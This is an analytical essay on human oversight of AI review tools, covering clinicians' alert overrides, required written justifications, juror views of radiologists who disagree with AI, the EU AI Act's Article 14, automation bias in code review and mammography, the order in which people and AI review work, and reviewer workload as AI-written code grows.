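Yet when two pharmacists assessed 307 of these overrides, they judged 79% appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of overrides from most types of alert, so the overall figure may differ. Still, many physicians who left no usable reason evidently had one. Similarly, the Boston study's 62 prescribers chose "other" for 80 overrides without explaining why, but the patients' notes suggested a possible reason in 70 of those cases.

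Claims about the past are more reliable than promises about the future, but people mostly give promises as their reasons. In the Boston study, 81% of claims that a patient had already tolerated the two drugs matched the record, which showed that the patient had taken them together for long enough. Prescribers kept only 60% of their promises to adjust the dose and broke most of their promises to monitor the patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease, for which the three most common reasons were that the doctor would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient.

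Other doctors in that study wrote that another physician should handle the matter. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found similar reasons and noted that other users often can't see them. A doctor can therefore leave a problem to a colleague who never learns of it.

Of the reasons people give for overriding a finding, the most useful for improving the AI reviewer is that the finding was wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) found that only 22 of 493 clinicians in six intensive care units chose this reason, in 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked 93 of these and agreed that the override was appropriate in 66% of cases. They agreed with 83% of the allergy overrides but none of the 15 drug interaction overrides, where the warnings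 were accurate and the patients were at risk. A report that the AI was wrong is therefore worth following up, but it is a poor basis for switching off a check automatically. Staff at this hospital rarely followed up, and corrected the patient's allergy list in only one of the 48 allergy cases.

Reasons chosen from a menu are easy to count but may be less accurate. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* reviews systems that require doctors to state what a drug is for. In one study, doctors who picked from a list were less accurate than those who typed their own answer. In another, accuracy fell with each option added to the list. Two other studies found fewer orders listing unapproved purposes but no fall in total use of the drugs, so doctors may have given a different purpose for the same prescription.

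The menu of responses to an AI finding could be short, but it needs to separate "this is wrong" from "this is true but acceptable here," since only the first is a complaint about the AI and the other is a judgment about the work. If people can also choose "I'll deal with it later," the system should create a task with a date and an owner, because people mostly don't keep such promises otherwise.

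### Whether writing a reason improves the decision

The best evidence that requiring a written justification can improve decisions comes from antibiotic prescribing. Meeker and colleagues (2016) studied clinicians who prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that the drugs don't help. A prompt required one group to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. According to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in that group and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* puts the effect at 7 percentage points and adds that a smaller pilot study found no significant effect. Inappropriate prescribing rose again after the researchers removed the prompt, according to ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral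 Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017).

A later trial with opioids was less encouraging. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, randomized 48 practices and followed 22,616 patients with new pain. All the clinicians saw a short guideline when they ordered an opioid, and those in half of the practices were also asked to type a justification. The adjusted odds of a prescription were 26% lower in the practices that asked for a justification, but the result is compatible with anything from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had expected about 20% of patients to get an opioid, but only 3.1% did, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

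The trial also tested monthly emails that compared clinicians with their peers. Practices assigned to the emails prescribed significantly less, but the difference was just as large in the months before the first email, so it's doubtful that the emails caused it.

The antibiotic trial may have done better partly because a clinician who typed nothing got an entry in the record stating that no justification had been given. The committees that governed the opioid trial's software asked the researchers to leave such entries out. Both trials were based on the idea that people behave better when their reputation is at stake. A blank that nobody notices doesn't affect anyone's reputation, and the Saudi physicians who typed "CCCC" presumably didn't expect anyone to read that either.

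The trials differ in too many other ways to settle the point. But an organization that wants required reasons to improve decisions should at least have a colleague read some of them, which limits how many findings can reasonably require a reason.

### The risk of disagreeing with a stored finding

A checker who is allowed to overrule a finding may still be afraid to. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. The jurors read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality, and the researchers varied what they told the jurors about an AI. These are the results for a missed brain bleed.

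| What jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% |
| AI also found nothing, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI had flagged the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein suspects people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, which makes contradicting it look reckless. Jurors who learned how often the AI was wrong were more lenient.

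Storing the finding turns this attitude into a risk for the radiologist. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. Suppose 95 of every 100 flags are false. A radiologist who correctly rejects all 95 gets no credit, because nobody sues over a normal scan. If she wrongly rejects one of the other five, the patient's lawyer can show the flag to a jury. Accepting a false flag is much safer for her, because the patient goes through the extra scan and the worry.

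The other rows also favor agreeing with the AI. A radiologist who agrees with the AI that a scan is clear is no worse off in front of a jury, and better off if the jury hears how seldom the AI misses anything. Fear of being sued therefore discourages people from rejecting findings, and a clean AI result helps protect them from blame, much as Kentucky's bail recommendations did for judges.

Jurors seem to credit visible care. In a second experiment from the same team, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. The two versions differ in both the number and timing of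 readings, so the study can't show which swayed people.

The penalty for disagreeing may also depend on what the AI recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked American and German adults, and 248 German physicians, to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated a doctor who accepted the advice at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and one who rejected it at 4.74. German physicians, who act as court experts in their country, showed a similar gap. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made little difference to the ratings. However, the researchers had decided in advance to treat ratings as equivalent if the gap was smaller than a medium-sized effect, so there could still be a mild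 penalty.

An AI reviewer usually objects that work departs from accepted practice, which is when overruling it looks worst. But the exceptions that need human judgment also depart from accepted practice.

All of these participants read a short description on their own. Real jurors hear experts and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them. But a radiologist can become cautious without losing a case, and lawyers who negotiate settlements will guess what jurors would think.

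Deleting the findings would remove the evidence, but it would also stop anyone from measuring the AI's errors or learning from a missed diagnosis. A better protection is to store each finding with the AI version that produced it and the error rate for that kind of finding. The checker can add a sentence on why they disagreed. Hospitals could also state in writing that they expect staff to reject a certain share of findings, so that an override doesn't look like defiance.

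### What Article 14 does and doesn't guarantee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will give the people who oversee a high-risk AI system formal power to overrule its output or to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly.

None of these rules apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. The date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

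Many AI reviewers will stay outside the rules even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include reviewing ordinary software or scientific manuscripts. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those meant to improve work a person has already completed. A reviewer of finished work might qualify for this exemption, but not if it profiles individuals, which a tool that evaluates job applicants probably does. A prescription checker is covered only if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

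Where Article 14 does apply, it doesn't clearly forbid hard stops. It protects the people the organization assigns to oversee the system, and a hospital could assign that role to a pharmacist instead of the prescriber. The power to leave the system unused in a particular case also doesn't obviously prevent an employer from requiring staff to run every item through it, because the article mainly covers how providers design systems. But a mandate that leaves no way to proceed without the AI would at least be hard to reconcile with the article.

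Article 14's only requirement on automation bias is that overseers be able to stay aware of it, but warning students about the bias did not protect them from it in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment. The article also lets overseers overrule an output but does not protect them from a lawsuit if they are wrong.

### Whether a right to overrule excuses a bad tool

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring people to oversee these algorithms can do harm. Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful." Green objects first that people can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and are poor at telling which is which. Green's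 second objection is that if the oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look safe and lets an agency adopt a tool it could not have defended on its merits. When the tool fails, the official who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification and evidence.

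One reply is that the evidence shows only that badly designed oversight fails. An organization can supply the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, such as real power over the outcome and knowledge of the situation. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes institutional rules that make them justify their decisions and answer to others. This is closer to Green's position than it first appears, since both move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution.

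Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people in these systems do more than correct errors. They may be there to explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect, slow things down or take responsibility. Someone who is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes could still be good at some of these. The law should therefore state which job the person is there to do and equip them for it. This is a fair correction to Green, but it doesn't help a mandate whose stated purpose is to catch errors.

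The policies Green examines put a person in charge of checking an algorithm, whereas a review mandate adds an AI to checking that people already did with some success. His argument applies more strongly to the findings themselves. If an organization answers complaints about a poor AI reviewer by saying that staff can always overrule it, the organization is using their authority to excuse the tool. In Philadelphia, clinicians could overrule the alert with a phone call, but four patients still waited for their drugs.

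## Deciding whether the person or the AI looks first

A checker with full authority to overrule the AI may still examine only the parts the AI flags. An organization influences this by choosing when the checker sees the AI's findings. There are four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the checker has seen before starting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's whole review | A code reviewer opens a change and finds an AI review already there |
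| Side by side | Nothing, but findings appear on the work | Software marks suspicious areas on a scan |
| Person first | Nothing until they have recorded a judgment | A radiologist enters a diagnosis, then sees the AI's |
| Author first | Work that the author has already corrected | A developer runs the AI review before asking a colleague to look |

The first two are the easiest to set up. They are also the ones most likely to turn two checks into one.

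### Why a second check has to be independent

Suppose two people each find 60% of the errors in a batch of work. If they search independently, together they will miss only 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4). If the second person looks only where the first one looked, together they will still miss 40%.

Hospitals have tried to get this benefit by requiring two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The second nurse should work out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses carried out a complete one for 93% of them. But only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information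 that could influence the second.

Where the hospital required a double check, doses that got one had about as many errors as doses that didn't. Where the check was optional, double-checked doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses who ask for a check may have a particular doubt and pay closer attention, but the study was observational and can't confirm this. It also can't show how well independent checks work, because it included so few. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

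A person who starts from an AI's review is in much the same position as a nurse who already knows the first nurse's answer.

### How an AI review changed what developers looked for

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested the AI-first arrangement on 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic, in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions.

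In one arm, the developers had no AI. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a simulated perfect review that pointed out every planted problem. The researchers wrote that review themselves and asked ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated.

| | No AI | GPT-4 review | Simulated perfect review |
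|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found in a typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Its reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, yet the developers who received them found no more of these problems than the developers who worked alone. The reported figures imply that developers with the reviews found only roughly 14% to 22% of the problems GPT-4 missed, depending on how many of its correct comments they kept. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians and because the missed problems may have been harder to find. GPT-4 missed some serious problems, such as code in one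 program that used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert a number to hexadecimal.

The AI did make the reviews longer, from about 16 sentences to 28, but most of the additional material was minor. Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other comments 1.6. So the person who wrote the code would have had more to read without learning of additional serious problems.

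The AI did not save time either. Reviews took longer on average in both AI groups, but the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Developers with an AI review still had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code.

Individual reviews covered about as many lines with the AI as without it. But developers who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines, while those working without AI found problems in different places. A second reviewer therefore adds less if both reviewers start with the AI's comments. Even without AI, what reviewers see first can affect what they find. In an earlier experiment that Tufano and colleagues cite, 106 developers and students were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first.

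### What the simulated perfect review can and can't show

GPT-4 was a much weaker reviewer than the best current agents, so these results are out of date on the number of problems found. Developers kept most of what they were given, so a model that had listed 80% of the planted problems would almost certainly have led to better final reviews.

It applies less well to attention and time. The perfect review covered every planted problem, so no future model could improve on its coverage. Developers who received it still concentrated on the lines it mentioned and saved no time. Better comments alone are therefore unlikely to make people search more widely.

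However, the perfect review identified every planted problem, so that arm can't measure how often developers catch what a current model misses. It also can't measure how they cope when a few wrong comments are mixed in with many good ones. The developers were new to the tool, and after a year of accurate reviews they might save time only because they had stopped verifying comments. The programs had between 75 and 528 lines, and being told where to look could help much more in a large change to unfamiliar code.

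Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own, though they didn't test this arrangement and accept that it won't save time.

### What radiologists miss when the software stays silent

Radiologists have read mammograms with this kind of automated reviewer for longer than any other profession has used one. US regulators approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on the image, in 1998. Radiologists were supposed to finish an initial reading before viewing the marks, but they generally didn't have to record that reading, so keeping to this order depended on their self-discipline.

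Early results were disappointing. After seven US facilities adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. They detected 84.0% of the cancers present, up from 80.4%, but with only 156 cancers in the later period, this increase could easily be due to chance.

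Lehman and colleagues (2015) then examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and found no benefit either. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Radiologists who read both with and without it were significantly less likely to detect a cancer when they used it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), blames how hospitals evaluated and introduced the software and how radiologists read alongside it, as well as the technology itself.

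Current mammography AI is far more accurate, so these figures are a poor guide to its average effect. Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Comparing results on the cases that the AI gets wrong is more useful.

In an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions sharply reduced the radiologists' accuracy, from 81% to 25% among those with moderate experience. The initial run of correct suggestions resembles what happens under a mandate, where staff see a mostly accurate AI reviewer every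 day.

Those figures compare good suggestions with bad ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms alone. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with a commercial AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed. Readers detected a median of 71% of these without the AI and 39% with it.

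This comparison is the one needed to measure how a mandate affects independent detection. The same people judged the same unflagged errors twice, so the fall can't be due to the missed cancers being harder. However, the study is small, and every reader used the AI in the second round. Nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers the AI had missed, a far higher share than would occur in a screening program.

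Eye tracking only partly explains the fall in detection. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. That reduction of about 6% seems too small to explain a 32-point fall. Readers probably also looked at some of the cancers and let the lack of a mark reassure them.

False alarms did less harm than missed cancers. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they read without AI. The AI attached a suspicion score to each mark, and readers may have taken a low score as a sign that an area they would otherwise have worried about was harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since people can dismiss false marks. They also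 warn against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

Narrower attention isn't always harmful. In a 2025 experiment by Gommers and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, and they were more accurate overall. Looking mainly where the AI points is efficient as long as it points to the right place, but it harms the women whose cancers the AI misses.

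### Physicians who could choose whether to look

Checkers might be harder to mislead if they know a lot about AI and can decide whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with the usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors.

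About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who got only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some flawed ones, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Since half of the second group's cases had no planted error, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

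Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone, or how much the 20 hours of training helped. But neither the training nor having a choice made them safe. Radiologists in a 2026 study from Milan had a different kind of choice, and it didn't protect them either. They changed their decisions to follow deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

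One trial in real clinics found no sign of this. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some specialists received an AI report about the patient before the consultation. A classifier trained to tell their notes from those of colleagues who received no report did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either.

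That result suggests that physicians did not copy the report wholesale. It is weaker evidence that they avoided repeating its errors, because the two sets of notes could look alike on average even if a few physicians each week repeated one. The AI's job also differed from a reviewer's, because it prepared information for a consultation that the physician then carried out in person, rather than judging finished work.

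### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection to adopt. Experiments partly support this advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

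| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion at once | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The prompts helped, but people who had them still did much worse than people with no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that answering first works better than a pause. Over all the questions, people using these designs did no better than those who saw the suggestion at once (57% and 56% correct). Presumably they did worse on the questions the AI got right, which roughly offset their gains on the ones it got wrong.

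Participants also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more, which is a problem for a mandate because it has to work for everyone. Showing the AI's confidence didn't noticeably help, although Dratsch had suggested something similar for mammography in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

These participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested professionals instead. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis first.

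Radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately agreed with them on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. On findings where experts seldom disagree, seeing the AI's answers immediately made radiologists slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). These differences are small, and the study had few participants. The difference in agreement almost disappeared for conditions that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists checked those more carefully.

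Answering first took no extra time in this study. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual radiologists varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Fogliato and colleagues point out that other ways of prompting people to think have taken extra time. A compulsory 30-second wait does so by design. Requiring a recorded judgment adds little time for someone who would have read the whole work anyway, but for someone who would have read only the findings, it adds the entire reading, which the mandate depends on.

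### Giving way, or refusing to budge

When the person looks first, some people abandon their own correct answer as soon as the AI disagrees, which is a common objection to this arrangement. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students worked through a diagnosis before and after using an AI chatbot. More students improved (65) than got worse (26).

The radiologists in the veterinary study had the opposite problem. After seeing the AI's results, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. They had some reason to keep their answers, since only about half of the AI's flags matched the expert consensus. But the AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they probably also rejected a good deal of correct advice. People may find it harder to give up an answer once they have committed to it.

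Stubbornness of this kind can cancel most of the gain from the AI. At the clinic whose AI flags 40 of 50 errors, staff who see the findings first and stop looking for errors themselves catch 36. Now suppose staff have to record their own judgment first. They find 30 errors, as they did before they had the AI, of which 26 are among those the AI flags and four are not. The AI can then show them 14 errors they missed. If *r* is the share of these that they accept, the total is:

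30 + 14·*r*

Having the person look first catches more errors than having the AI look first only if staff accept more than about 43% of the AI's corrections (*r*). The clinic catches about 43 errors if staff accept 90% of the corrections, but about 31 if they accept 5%, which makes the AI nearly useless. In both cases, staff find four of the ten errors that the AI missed, which nobody finds when staff wait for the AI.

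In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain, then reconsidered after reading advice from GPT-4. Many changed their answers, and their decisions became more accurate. However, no group reconsidered without the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

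An organization can raise *r* without showing the findings earlier. It can require people to respond to each disagreement, at least for findings they can confirm quickly, or send unresolved disagreements to a third person. The saved first answer also shows when someone dropped a right answer or kept a wrong one.

A record of the checker's first judgment is of little use if the checker can enter it without examining the work. A checker who only has to enter "approve" or "reject" to unlock the AI's review can click "approve" in a second and then start work. Asking for something more specific, such as the most serious problem found or the part of the work they are least sure about, makes the first judgment harder to fake.

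### What developers want, and giving the findings to the author

Developers often prefer to see the AI's review first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected vehicles. Ten employees each reviewed two real code changes, one with an AI that presented a summary and a list of possible problems at the start, and the other with an AI that answered only when asked.

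Most participants preferred the AI-led version, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Those who knew the code well were more inclined to want the AI only on request. The researchers interviewed participants and watched them work but didn't measure how many bugs they found, so the study can't show whether the version people preferred made them more accurate. The meal experiment is a reason not to assume that it did.

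One participant expected to get "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and miss other problems as a result. This risk is probably greatest when reviewers don't know the code, because they can't easily tell what the AI missed, yet that is also when its help is most welcome. Another participant thought the AI-led version would most help colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it. That is a fair point, since reviewers who were finding almost no problems on their own have little to lose by seeing the AI's review first.

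The participant who worried about being influenced by the AI also suggested a compromise. The AI would first summarize what the code does, then the reviewer would look for problems, and then the AI would point out any others. The reviewer would still get help understanding the code before looking for problems. The summary could still mislead, since an AI may describe what the code is meant to do and miss that it does something else.

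Other participants wanted the AI to review a change before its author submitted it, and surveys of developers have found the same preference. This order has a clear advantage when a second person will check the work afterwards, because the author, who knows the work best, can fix the flagged errors, and the second person then reads it without seeing the AI's comments. Suppose the author at the clinic fixes 36 of the 40 flagged errors. A colleague who reads as carefully as staff did before the mandate would find about seven of the remaining 14, bringing the total to about 43.

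That matches the best result for a single checker who records a judgment first, but it takes two people. It also depends on the colleague reading with the same care, which the arrangement makes harder. Only 14 of the 1,000 prescriptions still contain an error, down from 50, so the colleague will find errors much less often. They also know that an AI has already checked the work. Authors may take less care too, if they expect the AI to catch their mistakes. Tufano and colleagues left the effect on authors for future research, and the WirelessCar experiment didn't test it.

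At Penda, the clinician who writes the note is also the only person who checks it. So giving the AI's findings to the author is the same as showing a reviewer the note and the findings side by side, and adds no independent check.

### Choosing an order for each kind of finding

An organization can use a different order for different kinds of AI review. A warning that a dose exceeds the maximum should reach the prescriber at once, because it doesn't suggest that the rest of the prescription is sound. A general review of a diagnosis or a software design does suggest that the parts it doesn't flag are sound, so it is worth holding back until the checker has recorded a judgment.

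Holding back the AI's review until the person has looked makes most sense when a missed error would be serious and the person is good enough to find some of what the AI misses. For routine work where neither is true, showing the AI's review first is a reasonable way to save effort, as long as nobody then counts the person as a second, independent check.

When two people review the same work, one can start from the AI's findings while the other sees none of them until they have finished their own review. This would preserve some of the variety that Tufano and colleagues saw among developers working alone. The software has to hide both the AI's findings and the first person's comments from the other reviewer, because those comments will reveal most of what the AI said.

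The person can also look first only when the AI's feedback can wait. A journal can easily wait until a referee has submitted a report before sending the AI's feedback on it, but a doctor ordering a drug in an emergency needs the allergy warning before the order goes through.

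## Matching the volume of work to human checking time

Whatever the order of review, the checker needs time to read the work. Checkers often lack that time once AI also helps write the work, because people can then produce drafts faster than their colleagues can read them. Reading the AI reviewer's comments also takes up some of that time.

Suppose a developer has five hours a week to review colleagues' code and receives 20 changes, so each gets 15 minutes. With AI coding tools, the colleagues submit 40 changes, which leaves 7.5 minutes for each. An AI reviewer also posts three comments on every change, and checking each comment against the code takes a minute. That leaves the developer 4.5 minutes per change to look for problems the AI missed.

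If *T* is the time available, *N* the number of items, *k* the number of AI comments on each and *q* the time needed to check a comment, the reading time left per item is:

*t* = *T*/*N* − *k*·*q*

The AI's comments may also save time, for example by explaining unfamiliar code. But they would have to make 4.5 minutes of reading as useful as 15 used to be. If the developer still read each change for 15 minutes and also checked the comments, reviewing would take 12 hours a week instead of five.

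### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by code changes merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

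The company reached the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and attributed a rise of about 50% to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, so they couldn't determine how much of it was due to AI.

By the end, the total volume of code changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

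| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a change, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Changes that got an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes that got any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | 50% | 50% |

AI review replaced part of human review, though people still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the percentages imply that about nine times as many changes as before went in without any human review.

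They also imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more changes than before, so reviewers had not given up. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work got a quick approval or no human review.

The study can't show whether people silently approved more changes because they had too many to read or because an AI had already reviewed them. Volume and AI review grew over the same months, and He and colleagues only describe the review trends, with no comparison group. Giving reviewers more time will help only if lack of time is causing the silent approvals.

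Careful human review also remained slow. Before the surge, 90% of merged changes that got a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

### Whether the code got worse

The share of changes that developers had to undo fell slightly as human review declined. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a new feature there. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

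They are much weaker evidence that nothing was lost. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices the problem, and they fix many defects later instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues had no records showing whether those fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code, and they didn't measure outages or how hard the code had become to maintain.

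The AI reviewer may have caught what the missing human reviews would have caught, or quick human reviews may never have caught much. In either case the company could reasonably let people read less, but it would need to know which errors its people still find that the AI doesn't.

### What reviewers at Microsoft report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 Microsoft developers and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Of the survey respondents, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

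Most said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%), while 4% said it had made their reviews worse. Yet none of the study's four measures of AI use was linked to less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of reviews. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who didn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers were more likely to turn to AI, as one interviewee did after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

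Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% of respondents said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Similarly, 42% felt more pressure to review faster and 13% felt less. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

The results on quality and thoroughness may not conflict, because they come from different questions put to different people. The survey randomly assigned most respondents to questions about either AI review tools or the difficulties of reviewing, and only about 240 to 320 people answered each question about change. A developer could also sincerely give both answers. When ten code changes are waiting, AI review may be better than reviewing them without help, even if all ten get less attention than they would have in 2022.

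All of these figures are self-reports, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. The 78% therefore shows that developers value AI review, but not that they catch more errors.

Checking the AI's comments takes a noticeable part of reviewers' time. Of those asked how they respond to such comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant. For 28%, AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time. Because 54% said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, reviewers can't safely rely on checking the comments alone.

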